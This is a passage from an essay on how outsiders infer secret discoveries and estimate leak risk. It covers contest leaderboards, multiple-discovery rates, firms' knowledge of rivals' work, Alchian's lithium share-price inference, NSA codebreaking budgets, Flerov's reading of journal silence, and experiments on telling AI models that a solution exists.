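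This partly fits Chollet's story, because the strongest teams responded to a jump by submitting more often. The effect is small, though, and some of it may be circular, because teams that made more submissions late in a contest were more likely to finish in the top ten. Lemus and Marshall's threshold also counts many improvements much smaller than the breakthroughs Chollet had in mind. They measured how often teams submitted, and didn't test whether anyone matched the new score or used the same idea.

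They also ran an experiment in which they randomly divided 220 students into 44 contests of five and gave half of the contests a leaderboard. Each contest lasted ten days and had a $50 gift card as the prize. Students had to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function. Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 submissions, and those without averaged about 8. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by 30 per cent of the average best score.

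These differences are large, but students without a leaderboard received no feedback, even on their own entries, and that alone would make it harder to improve their predictions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from seeing what rivals had achieved.

Lemus and Marshall used the Kaggle data to estimate a model in which players without a leaderboard could still see their own scores. The leaderboard's benefit was much smaller in this model, where it raised the number of submissions by about 21 per cent and the best score by 1.7 per cent. It lowered the best score in about a fifth of the simulated contests. Theory also gives reason to expect mixed results. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models competitors who learn from each other's progress that a project is feasible, but who may slacken if they find themselves behind. *Public Leaderboard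 Feedback in Sampling Competition*, by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), shows that a leaderboard can reduce both effort and the expected quality of the winning entry when a contest has a fixed end date.

### Scores compared with code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, compared seeing a rival's score with seeing the rival's work. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website for programming contests, for a two-week contest to write a program to analyse genetic sequences quickly and accurately. They ranked the volunteers by skill and randomly assigned them to three groups of nearly equal size and ability.

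Entrants in the closed group saw everyone's scores and rankings but nobody else's code. Those in the open group saw the scores and could also read and reuse every program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
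| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that put an entrant in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |

Entrants in the closed group reported working 14 hours each, against 10 in the open group, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But their scores remained far apart. The leader finished on 71, and 47 was enough for the top tenth, although everyone could see that higher scores were possible. In the open group, where 30 of the 33 entrants read other people's programs, the corresponding scores were 100 and 94. For this problem at least, seeing a better score helped people catch up much less than seeing the code behind it.

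That favours Spedding's side of the argument, with some reservations. Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each set of rules, so a single brilliant entrant could have affected a whole group's results, and they warned against assuming that openness would produce better programs elsewhere. The prizes also differed, because half of the open group's money went to people whose code the winners had reused. Most importantly, nobody doubted that the task was possible. Entrants were gradually improving a program, so they could learn from a rival's score only how much better they could do.

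### False rumours and the four-minute mile

A false rumour of success has an advantage over a true report as evidence, because there is no method behind it to leak. *On Really Trying* reprints a 1984 magazine story about a group of Ms. Pac-Man players in Montana. They had almost given up on one part of the arcade game when an acquaintance returned from a tournament and told them that other players had mastered a manoeuvre in that part. They worked on it for five days straight and found a way to do it. They later learned that he had misspoken and that the other players had done it in an earlier, easier part of the game.

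Bill Atkinson, a programmer at Apple, worked out how to make windows overlap on a screen because he thought he had seen it done at Xerox's research centre. Xerox's researchers had never managed it. The statistician George Dantzig arrived late to a class at Berkeley, copied two problems from the blackboard as homework and solved them, not knowing that they were famous unsolved problems. Because he thought they were homework, he could assume that they had answers and also that a student could find them.

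These cases show that false confidence can lead to a real solution. They can't show how often it does, because a group that spent five days on a mistaken rumour and failed would have had no story to publish in a magazine. People also embellish these stories as they retell them. Mathematicians have told versions of the homework story about John Milnor and several others.

The four-minute mile is a more famous example, and the running records allow a better check. In the popular version, people thought a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Roger Bannister ran one in 3:59.4 at Oxford on 6 May 1954. In this version, many other runners then realised that they could do it too, and soon did.

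The world record for the mile had been approaching four minutes for decades. It fell from 4:10.4 in 1923 to 4:01.4 in 1945, when Gunder Hägg of Sweden set it, so breaking four minutes required a further improvement of only about 0.6 per cent. The record then stood for nine years, perhaps because the war had disrupted athletics outside neutral Sweden, where Hägg and his main rival, Arne Andersson, had been racing, and because Swedish officials banned both men soon after Hägg's record for breaking the rules on amateur status. The nine-year gap could also suggest a mental barrier, but there is little sign of one over a longer period. The record improved by 9.0 seconds in the 22 years up to 1945 and by 10.1 seconds in the next 21.

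Only one other runner, the Australian John Landy, broke four minutes for the mile within a year of Bannister's run. He ran 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days after Bannister. Three more men broke four minutes in a single London race on 28 May 1955, and one of them, Chris Chataway, had paced Bannister at Oxford.

Landy is the best evidence for the popular version. He had run about 4:02 several times before Bannister succeeded, and he ran four seconds faster soon afterwards. But he had also gone to Finland to find faster tracks and stronger opponents, and Chataway was pushing him in the race. The news may have helped him, but he already knew he was within about 1 per cent of the goal.

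### Puzzles with stated odds

Psychologists have tested the effect of confidence more directly. Payne and Duggan, in *Giving up problem solving*, gave people water-jar problems, which involve measuring out a certain amount of water using only jars of fixed sizes. They told participants the probability that a problem was solvable. In three experiments, people spent longer trying when the stated probability was higher.

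The earlier calculation about repeated attempts assumed that teams behave this way. However, Payne and Duggan measured this using only unsolvable problems, so the extra effort could never produce a solution. They showed that a feasibility signal can make people persist, but not how many more problems people solve as a result.

Knowing that somebody else has the answer can also make people give up sooner. Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017), in *On the prospect of knowing*, had university students look for words in scrambled letters. Some knew that they would see the answers once they stopped, and across four experiments this could make them less persistent. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish next month might also decide to wait, although it would have more to lose than the students. Waiting is less attractive if the rival is likely to keep the method secret.

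### AI models and the missing hint

AI models are in some ways better subjects than people for these experiments, because a researcher can run the same model on the same problem many times, change one sentence of its instructions, and be sure that no run remembers another. But the closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied something other than whether the model was told that a solution exists.

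Some experiments gave models hints about the solution. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 40 puzzles with written clues from the people who set them. Removing the clues lowered the scores of two models, GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 15.0. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more sets of clues, and a single set made a difference of less than 5 points. Such clues are mostly direction signals. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) went further and gave models the answer to a mathematical problem, or an equation that produced it.

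Other researchers tested whether models recognise problems that have no solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered elementary school problems to make them unsolvable. Without extra help, no model scored above 15 per cent, because the models generally assumed that an answer existed and made one up. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) paired sound engineering problems with flawed versions and warned some models that a problem might be impossible. With the warning, five models solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one in 39 of 45 cases. If a model already assumes that a problem can be solved, a hint that a solution exists adds little information, at least on problems that look like schoolwork.

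Famous open problems may be different, because a model can recognise them and conclude that they are hopeless. To prevent this, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) told models not to infer that a conjecture was unsolvable "because it is labeled open", and not to stop when a first approach failed. Every model got this instruction in the follow-up attempts, so we can't tell whether it helped. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century, and that all it took was telling the model not to give up. But we can't tell from a single success what the model would have done without the encouragement.

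A model can expect to solve a set of problems and still fail at most of them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling each of 100 conjectures. It settled 9 of the 87 in the main count, or about 10 per cent.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) tested AI agents on 40 research problems that people or machines had recently solved. Without web access, the agents solved between zero and seven. With it, they solved up to 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. This gain was much larger than that from any of the clues in *Puzzling-Bench*, but it came from obtaining the method itself.

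The *OpenFrontiers* collection could supply most of what the missing experiment needs. It contains 110 recently solved problems and 90 that are still open. A researcher could tell a model, truthfully or falsely, that a solution exists, or say nothing, and give it no web access in any of these conditions. However, the low success rates would make an effect hard to detect. If a model solved 4 of 40 problems without the hint and 8 with it, chance could easily explain the difference, so the researcher would need somewhat easier problems or a great many runs.

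## How often discoveries are made twice, and how fast firms learn of each other's work

Knowing how often separate teams reach the same result independently helps in judging whether a short lead time points to a leak. Sociologists began collecting cases of this about a century ago, and economists have since measured how common they are in a few fields. Most discoveries have few duplicates, but those that look valuable in advance have many more.

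### Lists of famous coincidences

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the best-known list of such cases, with 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Standard examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who went to the patent office within hours of each other). The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it.

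By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of discoveries made more than once. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the ones made only once need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was the work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries, and they couldn't have copied them from work nobody had seen.

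These lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often discoveries are made more than once, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made and people who tried and failed. Merton (1963) accepted this limitation in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified, since nobody knew how many scientists, of what ability, had to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

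Fame adds a further bias, because historians and patent lawyers have searched hard for other inventors of the telephone but not for other inventors of minor improvements, such as a slightly better hinge. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), avoided part of this problem by first listing about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 and then checking each for multiple inventors. He judged multiple invention to be common, but his list covered notable inventions, so it can't show how common multiple invention is among ordinary ones.

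### Counting ordinary discoveries

One way to include ordinary research is to ask a random sample of scientists, as Hagstrom did in the United States in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, the survey took place in 1966 and covered 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of these, 63 per cent had been "anticipated" at least once, meaning that somebody else had published their discovery first. Sixteen per cent had been anticipated more than once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project.

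Clancy assumed that the scientists were, on average, halfway through their projects, which puts the risk for a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. This fits the much larger career figure, because a scientist who runs a 2.5 per cent risk on every project has a 63 per cent chance of being scooped at least once in about 40 projects. The survey relied on scientists' own judgement of whether somebody else's discovery was the same as theirs.

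*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses better records. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. The archive is therefore a nearly complete record of finished projects, including many that never reached a journal.

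Hill and Stein defined a race as two or more teams uploading the same or a very similar protein structure before any team's version became public. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, or just under 5 per cent of the total. They estimated that a finished project had a 2.9 per cent chance of being scooped by a competitor. Clancy describes the 2.9 per cent as the share of proteins that several teams discovered, but it counts only the projects that were scooped.

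In one race to determine the structure of an enzyme complex, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its own that September. Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, and Leiden uploaded a nearly identical one seven days later. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August, so Leiden was only two months behind despite having had no access to Irvine's structure. Someone who knew only the publication dates might easily have suspected copying.

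Hill and Stein's main count is conservative. They excluded races in which the structures came out less than two weeks apart, as well as teams that had collected their data but had not uploaded a structure when the winner's appeared. Where they had the necessary dates, they found 1,778 of these slower teams, compared with 979 that lost after uploading, so including them would nearly triple the number of losers. Not all of the slower teams rediscovered the structure independently, though, because they could look at the winning structure while they finished their own. They were about 8 percentage points more likely than the losing teams that had already uploaded to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure.

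In another respect, the count may be too high for the present purpose. Hill and Stein could show that neither team in a race had seen the other's published structure, but they could not rule out that one had heard about the other's project. Crystallographers once had an informal rule against starting work on a protein if they knew a colleague was already studying it, but the rule broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. Some of the races may have started with a rumour, so the 2.9 per cent could include some inference as well as coincidence.

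### What counts as the same discovery

Other methods give very different rates, mainly because they use different tests of whether two discoveries are the same. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, used one of the loosest. They searched publications by researchers interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to disease, for technical words new to the collection. They counted a simultaneous innovation when several papers introduced the same word in the same year between 2007 and 2011 and the word then reappeared every year.

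Twenty-two papers had introduced the five words that passed this test. Painter and colleagues judged 19 of the papers to be independent because they shared no authors and did not cite each other. This shows that most of the coincidences they found were genuine, but not how often coincidences happen. To estimate that, Clancy used a wider set of 3,488 new words that appeared again in at least one later year. Of these, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, although some of those papers probably shared authors.

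Papers that introduce the same word also don't necessarily share a result. One of the five was "triglyceride", a type of fat. The papers that introduced it included a study of lung development in rats and another of metabolic disease in Samoans, and neither team had scooped the other in any ordinary sense.

Stricter tests produce very low rates. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists often cite together, on the theory that such papers report the same finding. He identified 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, a rate Clancy calculates as roughly 0.03 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the method can find a pair only if both papers attracted enough citations and the full text of several citing papers is available. Even these pairs vary in how closely they match, as Bikard noted in an article for INSEAD Knowledge.

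Patent disputes give an even lower figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something instead of the first to apply, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compared the 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014 with about 6.3 million patents from a similar period, a rate of 0.02 per cent. Rejected applications are a broader measure and give a much higher figure. Over about ten years, examiners cited 14 per cent of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting a later application. Many of those rejections concerned only part of an application, and Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of the patents had been fully reinvented. Some of the later applicants may have been imitators.

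Whether two discoveries should count as the same depends on what the secret is supposed to protect. A protein has one correct structure, so two successful teams will produce nearly the same answer. But the company with the underwater glue loses its advantage to anyone who sells a glue that sets in seawater, even if the recipe is completely different. If the company counted only identical recipes, it would underestimate its risk. A secret proof is vulnerable in the same way, because a rival can prove the theorem a different way.

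Publication also keeps these rates down. Most people who could have rediscovered a result stop trying once they read about it. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Rivals of a secret project don't get this warning and may continue until they succeed.

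### Crowded problems

The chance of a race also varies widely between popular and obscure problems. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how many citations each protein structure was likely to earn, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started. Structures near the top for predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and scientists finished them more than two months faster. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's main data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

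A well-funded, fashionable problem should therefore produce more duplicate discoveries than an average one, because the possible rewards attract more teams and a new instrument or technique often reaches all of them at about the same time. Funders can reduce duplication by supporting only one team, but Merton warned that this may also reduce the chance that anybody solves the problem.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how promising a project sounded and how much competition it faced. Researchers expected more competition for the promising projects, and said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when a project was very competitive. The questions were hypothetical, but there are few other experimental results on how scientists react to learning that rivals are at work.

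Scientists may overreact to competition because they tend to overestimate it. In the *Scooped!* survey, 822 structural biologists put the risk of losing a very promising finished project to a competitor at 27 per cent on average. The actual rate was 8.1 per cent for a comparable group of high-profile projects. A laboratory's belief that it has a close competitor is therefore poor evidence of one.

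The difference between popular and obscure problems matters a great deal over several years. Clancy projected the risk of being scooped over time by assuming that a rival's chance of succeeding is the same each year. The table applies his method to three annual rates. The 2.5 per cent rate is close to the measured average, 10 per cent is Clancy's illustration for an important discovery, and 30 per cent is an invented figure for a very crowded race.

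| Chance of a match each year | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 20 years | Time until a match is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% | 40% | 27 years |
| 10% | 19% | 88% | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 51% | 99.9% | 1.9 years |

If a rival matches an obscure result within two years, it is reasonable to look for a leak. In a crowded race, a match that quick is very weak evidence of a leak, because about half of all secrets would last no longer than that even without one. Frontier labs work on valuable, widely known problems, which presumably belong towards the bottom of the table, although nobody has measured the rate for them.

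The calculation is only a rough guide, because a problem may get easier as other knowledge accumulates, or people may lose interest in it. Clancy also assumed that a project takes one year. If it takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent risk covers both years, the chance that nobody else has published the result after 20 years rises from 54–67 per cent to 74–82 per cent.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

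Even Clancy's highest rate for ordinary research leaves a better-than-even chance that nobody will repeat a discovery for 20 years. This conflicts with the belief that somebody else would always have made it soon. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* supports that belief with lists of multiple discoveries and with evidence that ancient societies on different continents developed technologies in much the same order, with little or no contact. Even if he is right, a laboratory can't use similar sequences over thousands of years to predict whether its lead will last two years or fifty.

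Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* (2024) argues, by contrast, that hindsight makes accidental discoveries look inevitable. The French chemist Edouard Benedictus discovered shatterproof glass when he dropped a flask and noticed that a dried film of collodion inside held the broken pieces together. He put the discovery away until the growth of the car market gave him a use for it. The essay adds that nobody can rerun history to check whether a discovery was inevitable. The same objection applies to claims that a discovery was unique, because a rival who was close may have stopped when the news came out.

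Albert Einstein later said that special relativity, which he published in 1905, had been ripe for discovery. General relativity, his theory of gravity, is a better candidate for a discovery that would have taken much longer without him. The mathematician David Hilbert came close to its equations in 1915, but he had been following Einstein's unfinished work, so a near-duplicate like his doesn't show that a theory was about to appear anyway.

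Sometimes the first discovery has so little influence that later scientists effectively start again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but few people noticed until around 1900, when several botanists arrived at them almost at once, probably because the rest of biology had caught up. The microscope maker Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described the tiny organisms he saw but kept his lens-making methods secret. Although other people knew what his lenses could do, microscopes of the same power did not become generally available for many years.

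Wars have provided larger tests by cutting scientific communities off from each other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose research Clancy reviews, found that after the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike each year until the war ended, whereas the work should have stayed similar if most discoveries were inevitable. Military needs may explain some of this divergence, and titles are a crude measure of how similar discoveries are.

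Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different subjects during the Cold War. When contact improved, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Each side had evidently missed things the other knew. But the new ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics, which might mean that the most important results had already reached the other side or that both sides had found them.

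As a compromise, Merton proposed that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, each finding a part. On this view, losing one exceptional scientist would delay many results but prevent none of them. A project that depends on such a person could therefore have a long lead even on a popular subject.

Clancy concludes that duplicates are likely when people can see in advance that an idea will be important, and unlikely when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. An unexpected method in a neglected field should therefore be among the easiest secrets to keep. But once others hear that it has worked, they know the field is worth entering, and the yearly chance that another team finds the same method may then be much higher than when the first team began.

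### How soon firms find out

For a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms on how quickly technological information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months of the decision. They generally had information about its detailed nature and operation within about a year of its development.

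The two intervals are similar in length but start at different times. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals typically learn that the project exists when it is between a third and half complete. They learn in detail how the product works about four years after the firm decided to develop it. In between, for two years or more, they know roughly what the firm is trying to make but not how.

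Mansfield found that the information spread when employees changed jobs, engineers talked to their counterparts at other companies, and suppliers and customers passed on what they knew. Competitors also studied patents and took products apart. Some of these channels reveal details of the work as well as the project's existence, so his figures for how fast information spread combine leaks with inference. They cover ordinary industrial projects, not programmes with military security.

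A firm that knows how a product works must still learn to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner examined 48 new products and found that imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long, even with a finished product to study. This saving of about a third is much smaller than the four-fifths in the American warhead estimate, and it supports Spedding's view that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out the work. Even so, about 60 per cent of the patented innovations in the sample had imitators within four years.

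A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured the spread of knowledge by counting the years until a paper or patent was cited most often. The usual interval between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These intervals are longer than Mansfield's because a firm can know about a competitor's work for years before building on it. They also don't directly test his results, because citations refer to published work, while his survey included information that firms had tried to keep private.

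Some firms are better than others at using what they learn. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* compared 50 Japanese firms with 75 American ones in 1985. The American firms took 6 per cent longer to develop and introduce innovations according to American estimates, and 18 per cent longer according to Japanese ones. Their costs were also higher, by 10 and 23 per cent respectively. But the Japanese firms seemed to be faster and cheaper only when an innovation was based on technology from outside the firm.

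## What outsiders have read from money, staffing and silence

The firms in Mansfield's survey learned about each other largely because engineers, suppliers and customers talked. Other outsiders have had no inside help and have tried to work out what a secret programme was doing from share prices, a budget, or papers that stopped appearing. Several were right, but it is hard to find a case where the inference alone let anybody repeat the result.

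### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb and wondered which metal was essential to it. The candidates included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. RAND's Herman Kahn knew but wouldn't tell him, so Alchian used a government yearbook to find which companies produced each metal, then followed their share prices.

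The bomb programme would have to buy large amounts of the chosen metal, which would raise the producer's future profits, so anyone who knew or suspected this had a reason to buy the producer's shares. The method works best for small companies with one main product, because orders for a single metal would hardly move the share price of a large company such as DuPont.

The Lithium Corporation of America stood out from the other companies. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. Alchian had identified the right metal. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded its first bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Its first hydrogen bomb, in 1952, had used liquid fuel that needed extreme refrigeration.

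The memorandum is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from share prices in old newspapers.

| Date | Price of Lithium Corporation shares |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954 (last trading day before the test) | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 31 March 1954 | $11.375 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

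The shares gained 461 per cent in 1954. Three producers of the other metals gained between 61 and 64 per cent, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies gained 43 per cent.

These prices confirm that lithium stood out, but they don't match Alchian's memory. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memorandum in January, before the test. But the shares ended 1953 slightly lower than they began it, and reached $13 only three weeks after the test. If he did write the memorandum in January, he had seen a recovery from $3.50 to about $5, plus part of a steep rise that month. Most of the increase that Newhard documented came later. Alchian may have merged what he saw before writing the memorandum with what he saw afterwards.

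Struby (2024) therefore tested late 1953 separately in *Explosive returns*. He took the average weekly return from January to July as normal and added up each week's difference from that average from August onwards. By mid-November the Lithium Corporation's total was larger than chance would easily explain, and apart from one dip it stayed that way until mid-December. However, the result depends on which dates are used for the normal period. If that period ends in June instead of July, the result is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If it also includes the last nine months of 1954, nothing unusual shows up until the end of March, after the test.

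Investors had other reasons to buy. On 30 November 1953 the company reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of the year, compared with $16,446 a year earlier, and Struby suggests that people who knew this in advance may have been buying. Demand for lithium was also growing in greases and ceramics. Newhard didn't track the shares of Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, which would have been a useful check.

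Lithium wasn't much of a secret either. *Popular Science* had called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, mainly because it was a source of tritium, another bomb ingredient, and had speculated that bombs might contain lithium itself. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* described it as the key to a new hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport. Some of the buyers may just have been acting on press reports. Nobody could tell from the share price, either, whether the government wanted lithium as a fuel or as a source of tritium.

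The discovery would have been of little use to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Soviet scientists had proposed lithium deuteride in 1948 and tested a bomb containing it in August 1953, before the shares began to rise. Even so, after Castle Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, American officials refused to reveal what was in the fallout because they feared the Soviets would learn about the lithium.

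Alchian's method narrowed four candidates to one, which would have given a country without such a bomb a direction signal. That country would still have had to design the bomb, and even the Americans missed a reaction in the more common form of lithium in their fuel, which made Castle Bravo two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

### A leaked budget and a breakable code

Alchian got a hint about direction from share prices. A budget mostly shows what a programme can afford, which is useful to outsiders who can estimate what a particular achievement would cost. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that included the American intelligence budget. The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and the budget described an investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", meaning new ways to break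 codes.

Two years later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues suggested in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* what the money might have bought. They studied Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a procedure that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can overhear. Both computers start from the same very large prime number. The hardest part of breaking the procedure depends only on this prime, so an eavesdropper can do that part once and then break each connection that uses the prime with fairly little computation.

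This matters because many websites used the same few primes instead of each using its own. Adrian and colleagues did the calculation for a common prime of 512 bits (a measure of its length) and estimated that an academic team could break a 768-bit prime and a nation-state a 1,024-bit one. Breaking the most common 1,024-bit prime would let a nation-state listen in on connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would expose 66 per cent of the servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to protect their internal traffic.

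The last step was to compare the cost with the budget. LinuxSecurity's *How the NSA can break trillions of encrypted web and VPN connections* estimated that breaking one 1,024-bit prime would take about a year and cost a few hundred million dollars. It compared this with $11 billion a year for codebreaking, but that figure covered the whole American cryptologic programme, including intercepting signals. The agency could still have afforded the work, since $300 million is less than 3 per cent of $11 billion and it could have spread the cost over several years.

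The NSA's ability to afford such a break doesn't prove that it achieved one. Adrian and colleagues also cited other leaked documents, which described NSA attacks on VPNs that were consistent with a break. Together, the budget and the documents make a good case, but the agency has not confirmed it. A different weakness or stolen keys could have produced some of the same signs.

The inference didn't help anyone copy the NSA, because the mathematics was already public and the obstacle was the price. It was more useful to defenders, who could switch to longer primes or another method.

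### Advice without reasons

The NSA had recommended another method, elliptic curve cryptography, which isn't known to have this weakness. Freedom to Tinker (2015), a technology policy blog, explained that such recommendations were often ignored because the agency didn't explicitly justify them. Security experts were also reluctant to trust the agency after its apparent efforts to put hidden weaknesses into cryptographic standards.

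The agency had already puzzled them again in August 2015, when it announced that it would move to new methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in principle break both elliptic curves and older systems such as RSA. It had promoted elliptic curves for a decade, but now it advised organisations that had not yet adopted them not to spend much on doing so. It gave little explanation for the timing.

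Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes collected the resulting theories in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015). Some people thought the NSA had found a way to break elliptic curves with ordinary computers, and others thought it knew a powerful quantum computer was close. Another theory was that it could already break the proposed replacements and wanted everyone to adopt them. Less dramatic theories were that it wanted to distract Russia and China, or to distance itself from elliptic curves after the scandal over a random-number generator based on them.

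These theories could not all be right, and some called for opposite responses. A company that believed the first would abandon elliptic curves at once, while one that believed the third would keep them and avoid the replacements. The announcement was evidence that something had changed inside the agency, but it was about as likely under several of the theories, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Other evidence came from the agency's approved list, which dropped a smaller elliptic curve but kept a larger one. That would be odd if the agency had discovered that the whole method was unsafe.

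The NSA later explained that military equipment stays in use for decades, so it had to plan for quantum computers long before it knew whether anyone could build one. That may not be the whole explanation, but it doesn't require a secret breakthrough. Alchian had a short list of metals and a separate price for each, while the people who studied the NSA's advice had one ambiguous statement and could keep adding theories to fit it.

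### Journals that went quiet

A sudden silence can be easier to interpret if there is a record of what came before it. The young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes undergo fission, or split, on their own. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the scientific journals for news of fission and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years.

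Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so researchers in all three countries were unlikely to have lost interest at once. Secrecy was a better explanation, and the obvious reason for secrecy in wartime was a weapon. The 1940 paper on Flerov's own discovery had also met with silence, and JF Ptak Science Books relays an account that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. Flerov wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on one, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

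Flerov was right that American physicists were holding back important work, including the kind of paper that would have told him most. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes how researchers led by Glenn Seaborg discovered plutonium in California in December 1940 and submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

In early 1941, however, a reader who drew Flerov's conclusion from the silence would have imagined a project that hardly existed. *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014) shows that popular magazines had noticed by 1941 that American scientists had stopped talking about fission. Those scientists had not yet built a reactor or enriched any uranium. In April 1941 James Conant, a senior science adviser, still thought that "we are probably now doing all that prospective values justify" and didn't want to move more able people to the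 uranium work. The physicists had gone quiet because they were worried about what might be possible, and the large programme came later.

The Soviet government had other sources besides Flerov's letter, though some popular accounts give the letter much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. *Unread Pages*, an unsigned article on the website Military Review, says the Soviet leadership knew of British and American atomic work by the autumn of 1941. The first official order to organise uranium research followed in September 1942. According to the Wilson Center, both Stalin's scientists and his spies prompted him to start a small programme. Scientific Russia says the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the work in the West.

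Flerov's letter may have made the spies' reports more believable, or the reverse. Either way, he could offer only a sign that a bomb was feasible, which gave a reason to begin work but no information about how to build one.

### Science fiction and subscription lists

American officials faced the reverse of Flerov's problem, because when a stranger seemed to know about the bomb, they had to decide whether he had a source or had worked it out himself. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent who must destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. The story included pages of technical explanation and described the use of uranium-235, the form of uranium that the Manhattan Project was struggling to separate.

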